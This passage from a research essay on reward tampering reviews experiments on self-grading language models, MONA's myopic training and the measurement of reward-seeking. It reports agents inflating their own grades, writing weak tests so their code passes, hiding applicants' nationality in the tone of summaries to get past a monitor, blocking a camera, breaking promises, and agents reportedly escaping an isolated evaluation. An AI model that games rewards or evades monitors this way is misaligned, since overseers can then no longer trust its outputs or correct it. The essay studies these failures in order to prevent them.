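To try a more realistic case, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a neural network predicts which article a user will click and puts one at the top. If users like the top article, they become more loyal and their type visits more often. Users also become more interested in whatever article they were shown. The network can therefore become more accurate by learning users' tastes, by attracting users who are easy to predict, or by making tastes more predictable.

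Adding population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Better predictions might explain some of this, because an accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training caused more change, while at low accuracy they caused less. This pattern depended on the simulation's settings, and held when user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

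Swapping failed in this simulation. With selection, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed, and without selection it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think the environments diverged until the best recommendations in one no longer suited another.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* used a similar simulation to test correcting the selection score instead. It again had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, with 20 environments and 2,000 steps, and selection took place every 10 steps. Farquhar and colleagues ran it with 100 random seeds. They treated preferences as the delicate state and loyalty as part of the robust state, because they considered it acceptable for a site to win loyalty through good recommendations.

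The recommenders still trained on real clicks, but they were scored for selection as if users' preferences had followed a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines: the users' initial preferences, the preferences that would have followed from random recommendations, and a simple rule that makes each user's favourite topic slightly more attractive at each step. All three slowed the drift in preferences, and the random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and computing the corrected score added less than 15% to training time.

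Preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. Drift is faster when users see the same topic often, as they do with an accurate recommender. Correcting the selection score therefore removes only the extra drift that selection had rewarded.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested context swapping, which seemed to work at first because constant moves between environments slowed learning, and less accurate recommenders caused less drift. But training across many environments eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift then exceeded that of the other methods. They also identify two structural weaknesses. First, a learner eventually returns to each environment, so it can still benefit from changes it made earlier. With 20 environments and selection every 10 steps, it returns after two rounds of selection. Second, the environments develop separately, so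 none of them shows what would have happened if a learner had acted differently from its own starting point. A simulated baseline avoids both problems if the simulator is good enough.

### Reward models retrained on the policy's own answers

Several recent methods for language models retrain the reward model while the policy is still learning. They differ in how much the policy's answers can affect the labels that the reward model learns from.

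In *Cooper* (2025), the reward model's positive examples are the policy answers that a fixed rule accepts after comparing them with a reference answer. Another language model writes a negative example for each. The policy can affect which correct answers the reward model is trained on, but it can't get a wrong one accepted unless the rule has a flaw.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) derives the reward from a discriminator, a model that learns to distinguish the policy's answers from human demonstrations. At first, length may separate the two, and a policy can exploit a frozen discriminator by changing the length of its answers without improving them. If the discriminator is instead refitted to the policy's recent answers, the policy's influence on its reward becomes useful, because exploiting a feature produces the data the discriminator needs to stop rewarding that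 feature. The human demonstrations stay the same whatever the policy does.

The method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) has less of an outside check. It uses the current reward model's scores to select good and bad examples from the policy's answers, and trains the reward model on them. If the reward model overrates an answer, the answer may become a positive example and reinforce the error. The method's stop-gradients keep the reward model's update separate from that of a second network, which estimates values, but they don't prevent the policy's answers from shaping the reward model's data.

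*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that retraining part of a reward model on labels made from the original model's own scores improved results only a little. Adding information from the policy before each retraining worked consistently better, but it also gives the policy another way to influence its reward. An ordinary policy gradient would not reinforce the use of that influence, but an outer loop could, if a developer compared complete training runs by the scores from each run's own final reward model. Scoring every run with the same separate evaluator would avoid this, as long as none of the runs had influenced the evaluator.

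### When anticipating the retraining helps

Leaving out the steering term is not always safer. Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy trained without it exploits the reward model's errors, and that by the time retraining corrects one error, the policy is exploiting another. They propose restoring the term so that the policy accounts for how retraining will change each answer's score.

A simplified version of their correction shows why this can help. If the reward model gives an answer the score $r$ and the rater gives it the label $L$, one step of retraining changes the score by approximately

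$$-\eta\,(r - L)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Their correction adds a multiple of this change to the answer's reward. Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 5 and its true value is 3. With a truthful label of 3, the change is negative, so the correction penalizes an answer that the reward model overrates. But if the answer has flattered the rater into a label of 7, the change is positive and just as large, and the correction rewards the flattery.

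The experiments used only truthful labels. In the main one, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 500 rounds, choosing among eight candidate answers in each. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for the human rater, so the policy's answers could not change the rater's standards. Another language model compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness. Excluding ties, the policy with the correction won 63% of its comparisons with the standard one. A version that estimated the correction from the reward model's recent changes, without consulting the rater while choosing answers, won 55%.

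The 63% version's larger gain comes partly from having more information. It used the rater's judgments of all eight candidates to choose an answer, while standard training got a judgment only on the answer it had chosen. The 55% version is the fairer comparison, but its advantage is modest (242 wins to 201, with 374 ties) and comes from a single training run.

Other changes also helped in the smaller simulations without crediting the policy for steering. In one simulation, a larger reward model largely eliminated the problem, as did continuing to train the reward model on all past data instead of only recent samples. These changes seem preferable when the policy can influence its raters, because the correction would also reward the policy for corrupting their labels.

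## What tests on language models show

The recommenders in the previous section were small networks in a simulation, and the REALab agents could tamper only by moving blocks. A language model can do its task and influence its scorer in the same piece of text, which makes the two harder to separate. Researchers have tried two ways to do this. One excludes a model's grade of its own work from its reward. The other rewards each step according to how useful it looks to a supervisor who hasn't seen its results.

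### A model that grades its own answers

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* compares three ways of training two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles in one sentence. The experimenters had an outside score for every answer, which was correctness for the first two tasks and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, for the third.

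| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | the outside score |
| Honest | yes | the outside score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade was the reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition soon rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition its accuracy was about 0.20.

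Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition. On film reviews it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

These figures understate how much the models inflated their grades on easy tasks, because inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic was 0.75, so its inflation could be at most 0.25. Mistral inflated its grades while still doing the sums, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the task. A more accurate model also gains less from inflating. Compared with honest grading, always giving itself the top grade adds 0.25 to a model's average reward if its accuracy is 0.75, but 0.8 if its accuracy is 0.2.

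The reward can't directly explain the 0.55 that remained after separation. Each update in the Honest condition used the outside score, which depends on the answer but not on the grade. The grade's part of the update is therefore zero on average, for the same reason that corruption cancels in decoupled approval. Training didn't directly push the grades up or down, although changes to the answers could still affect them through shared weights. It therefore didn't directly correct any overconfidence the model started with. To get honest grades, a developer would have to reward accurate ones, for example with a proper scoring rule like the one for the counterfactual oracle.

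Some of the 0.55 may also come from the scale, because ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. A model that fairly judged such a summary to be good would count as inflating its grade. The gap of 0.37 between the two conditions better measures the reward's effect, though part of it comes from lower accuracy rather than higher grades.

### Why this is not decoupled approval

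The Honest condition replaces a channel that the model controls with one that it doesn't. This was possible because the experimenters already had an outside score for every answer, which developers who turn to self-evaluation usually lack. Decoupled approval is meant for cases without such a score, since it keeps using the insecure channel and relies on sampling the executed action and the query action independently.

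Independent draws would not fix self-grading, however. If the model wrote and graded one answer, then independently wrote a second, and the developer credited the second with the first one's grade, the model would gain nothing by inflating the grade, because the benefit would go to an unrelated answer. But it would also learn nothing about the task, because the grade would contain no information about the answer that received it. Decoupling can average out an error in a supervisor's score only if the score still depends on the quality of the query action.

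Another experiment separated the grade from the reward only halfway. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answer questions mostly about itself and then choose its own reward from 0 to 9. That number was the reward for the answer. The reply containing the number earned reward only for being a valid number, so training did not directly favour higher ratings. This closed the path from the rating reply to its own reward, but it left open the path

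$$\text{answer} \to \text{rating} \to \text{reward for the answer}.$$

The 60 runs had very different results. In some, the model learned to write answers that praised themselves, including one that described itself as worth "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Still, the self-praise is what one would expect from the causal diagram, since an answer that praises itself can raise its rating.

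### Training on foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a design close to the coupled approval agents in REALab, but with language models. The team at Google DeepMind included Sebastian Farquhar, the first author of the path-specific objectives paper, and Rohin Shah, who had discussed decoupled approval in the Alignment Newsletter. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $i$, the agent maximizes only

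$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is a supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can therefore learn to make long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look useful to the supervisor. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action that the agent carries out.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return and at least two of its steps were necessary but not sufficient on their own. One example is tampering with a sensor to collect undeserved reward later. Using the graphical test for control incentives, they prove that when choosing $a_i$, a MONA agent can have a control incentive on that step's state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning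 agent can have one on every state and reward from that step to the end of the episode.

The proof is short once one has the diagram. In ordinary training, there is a path

$$a_i \to s_{i+1} \to r_{i+1},$$

and $r_{i+1}$ is part of what the agent maximizes. In MONA it isn't, so a change to $s_{i+1}$ can't affect the objective for step $i$. This depends on the supervisor giving $r_i^A$ without looking at $s_{i+1}$. If approval depended on what happened next, there would be an arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r_i^A$ and the path would be open again.

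### Loans, tests and a camera

In the loan experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In each episode, it first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewritten version. Another copy of the model, which was not trained during the experiment, penalized the agent for mentioning nationality in the rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

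Both kinds of training used the same rewards. The ordinary agent received credit for the correct decision at both steps, while the MONA agent's rewrite received credit only for passing the monitor. Both agents soon passed the monitor almost every time, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. But the ordinary agent made better decisions than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the original applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

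The ordinary agent conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its rewrites. One applicant earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. In summaries that did not mention her nationality, the agent presented these figures as a point in her favour when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English.

This experiment is good evidence that rewarding a step for later outcomes can produce hidden messages, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the agent to hide them. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left it out and encoded it in the tone. They suggest that the model tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

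In another experiment, the agent wrote part of its own scoring rule. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program, and its reward depended on how many of the tests the program passed. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The ordinary agent learned to write correct tests that were too simple, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents tried the cheating strategy during training, so MONA's advantage did not come from failing to discover it. The model was too good at the task by default, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer. Farquhar and colleagues think this instruction probably affected how it learned.

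The camera experiment used a gridworld without a language model. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. If the agent first uses one block to obstruct the camera, it can push both blocks into the hole and get 1 for each. Blocking the camera therefore gives a higher total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

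The supervisor's approval came from the values of a policy that pushed in one block and left the camera alone. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task at all. Even with large errors, they found intermediate horizons at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera, but a developer would have to know which ones. The researchers could identify them because they already knew what cheating looked like.

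### Approval from a frozen model's outcomes

A developer could try to improve the approval signal by testing how well each step works. In another version of the loan experiment, the agent wrote the summary and a model with frozen weights made the decision. The summary received high approval if the decision was right. The agent still optimized only one step at a time, and it couldn't develop a code with the model making the decision because that model never learned.

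The agent began using nationality again, describing applicants more favourably if their nationality made accepting them the right decision, and less favourably otherwise. Favourable summaries made the frozen model more likely to accept applicants, so nationality influenced its decisions even though it had not been instructed to look for hidden information. Changing the nationality on the original applications reduced performance, as it had for the ordinary agent.

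A hypothetical example shows how one-step training could reinforce this. Suppose half of all applicants should be accepted, and the frozen model accepts half of those with neutral summaries, 60% of those with warm ones and 40% of those with cold ones. With neutral summaries, the frozen model is right 50% of the time. If the agent writes warmly about the applicants who should be accepted and coldly about the others, the frozen model is right 60% of the time. Approval for those summaries is 0.1 higher, so the policy gradient reinforces the tone immediately.

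In the causal diagram, the design had reopened the path

$$\text{summary} \to \text{frozen model's decision} \to \text{outcome} \to \text{approval for the summary}.$$

Freezing the decision-maker prevents it from changing in response to the agent, but the summary it reads still affects what it does.

Farquhar and colleagues call this version conceptually related to decoupled approval. The comparison suggests a risk for any decoupled design that judges query actions by running them in a separate copy of the environment. The query action can still influence that copy, even though the executed action can't. If the query action misleads whoever scores it, the resulting error depends on the query and doesn't cancel.

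Farquhar and colleagues rank the main options for how much approval depends on outcomes, roughly from safest to least safe. The loan example shows what each option might fail to prevent.

| How the supervisor arrives at approval | When a hidden nationality code could earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | if they mistakenly think it would help their own plan |
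| Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | if they mistakenly think the step is useful for another reason |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | if traders notice the code and expect it to pay off |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulation | if the tone sways their decision |
| Lets an AI finish the task in a simulation | if the AI responds to the code |
| Uses the real outcome of the whole episode | whenever the code improves the outcome |

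The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used this kind of approval in the main experiments. The prediction market shows that approval can reward tampering even when it isn't based on an actual outcome. If traders correctly predict that a hidden code will work but don't say why, the supervisor will approve it without understanding it.

### Tampering within a single step, and the cost of myopia

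Under MONA, the agent still has a control incentive on its current approval. In the programming experiment, the agent could still cheat at the second step by writing a program that recognized each test and returned the expected output. In a conversation, it could flatter the rater or argue persuasively for a bad answer. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why its action is good before the supervisor scores it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

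Myopia protects less when each step is larger. An agent that writes a whole script in one step could alter the grader and exploit the change before receiving a score. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the supervisor can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. For very capable systems, this might require steps too small to be practical.

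Decoupled approval could help with some of the tampering that remains, though not reliably with flattery. The MONA experiments did not combine MONA with decoupled approval.

MONA loses performance when a good strategy is one that the supervisor doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. A supervisor who scored moves by human foresight would probably have discouraged it. AlphaGo's reward was sound, so training on approval would only have made the program worse. In the loan and programming experiments, by contrast, the ordinary agent's extra reward came from behaviour nobody wanted. These experiments show that MONA can forgo reward from unwanted behaviour, but they don't measure how much useful performance it would lose on a task where outcomes are a good guide.

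Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation (Brinsa, *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI reported that some agents had also changed evaluation settings. The language-model tests of MONA had only two steps per episode, so they show little about agents that work for hours and can reach the systems that evaluate them.

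### When a model's goals differ from its training objective

A more basic objection to all these designs is that a control incentive is a property of the training objective, and a trained model may have learned to pursue something else. One agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a level learned to run to the right instead. The two behaviours looked the same until researchers moved the coin. Likewise, a model that never gained from tampering during training might still tamper later if that served a goal it had acquired in some other way.

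Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking from training but doesn't guarantee that the resulting model won't do it. Optimizing one step at a time also doesn't prevent a model from planning. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

The goal most relevant to tampering is reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

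Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model follows the grader's preferences or those of the developer's leadership by changing its beliefs about them. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies behave as they were trained to believe the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents need to include both preferences because, if they mentioned only the grader's, a model that cared about users might infer that users wanted the same thing.

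The tests used checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't complete its programming task without breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
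|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and 68 in the late one. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at a rate close to the 87%, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result.

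Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader against users, the developer's leadership or European law more than the early one did. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Choices between those other authorities changed much less from the early checkpoint to the late one. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the result.

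The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The replication was a smaller project done during a course, but it suggests that whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking depends on the details of the training.

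### What reward-seeking means for cutting paths

Some of these findings strengthen the case for removing the reward for tampering. Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred programming style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The cheating had nothing to do with programming style, so training that rewarded one kind of exploit had apparently made the models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general. A design that prevents training from rewarding tampering might therefore prevent wider reward-seeking as well. However, the experiments used models that had learned to cheat on tests, and the researchers did not measure whether decoupled approval or MONA would reduce reward-seeking.

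A reward-seeking model with accurate beliefs might also be easier to keep from tampering if the path from tampering to reward is cut. If the model cares only about the reward for its present step and knows that changing the grader can't affect that reward, it has no more reason to change the grader than the training objective gives it.

But a reward-seeking model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, and the o3 checkpoints acted on false beliefs. If a model learned in one environment that altering a test raises its score, it may try the same thing in an environment where a developer has removed that effect. The graphical test covers only actual paths from action to reward, not those that exist only in the model's beliefs. Training in the second environment could correct the belief if the model acted on it there, but a deployed model may no longer be learning.

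Cutting the path to tampering also doesn't teach a model to care about the task. Under decoupled approval or MONA, a model that tries to do what its users want and a model that tries to win approval can receive the same scores, and training then doesn't favor the first. MONA may even make modeling the supervisor more useful, since the agent learns its long-term strategy from the supervisor's judgment instead of from outcomes.

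Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such a model might instead have one of several similar motives, which are at least as plausible as pursuing the current reward and carry different risks. For example, a model that cared about how later training would change it would have a reason to influence the next reward model, even if its current objective gave it none.

### Traits that spread without causing reward

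Recent work on how training spreads behaviour identifies a further limit, which concerns correlation. Let $p$ be the fraction of a model's answers that have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Suppose an update raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average, with a small step size $\eta$. Adding up the changes for all answers with the trait gives

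$$\Delta p = \eta \, \mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait}, R) = \eta \, p(1-p)\left(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}}\right),$$

where the two averages are the rewards of answers with and without the trait. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. It has the same form as the earlier formula for whether decoupled approval reinforces tampering.

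A trait can spread without causing higher reward, because the equation contains a covariance. Suppose 20% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader. These answers are right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, but only because the model reasons about graders when it is also working more carefully. The covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.032$, so with a step size of 1, a single update raises the share of such answers from 20% to 23.2%. A causal diagram would show no path to cut from reasoning about the grader to the reward.

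*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this effect in a small policy for which every quantity can be calculated exactly. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers added a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched the changes. This resembles the confounding that made the simple Q-learning version of decoupled approval learn to tamper, except that the correlation here existed before training.

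The diversity of training may matter too. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours thinking about reward over skills that earn reward without doing so. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity can make it dominate even if it starts out very rare. This is because a skill that works in one environment gains only from training there, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can gain from training in all of them. If this holds for real systems, a developer who uses decoupled approval in a few sensitive environments and ordinary rewards everywhere else may still end up with a reward-seeking model.

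Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. The framework is meant to show which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. It could help distinguish tampering that spreads because it raises the reward from tampering that spreads because it accompanies something else. Path-cutting would remove the pressure behind the first kind of tampering but not the second.

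The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some reason to think that developers could measure this in advance. It bases its predictions on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. After one constant was fitted on a single run, predicted gains in reward across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with actual gains. The report also predicts, using only measurements from before training, whether particular misbehaviours would become more or less common under different reward functions. A developer could apply the same test to decoupled approval or MONA by scoring a sample of the model's answers under the new objective before training. If answers that reason about the grader still scored higher than the others, training would probably make them more common even though tampering was no longer rewarded.
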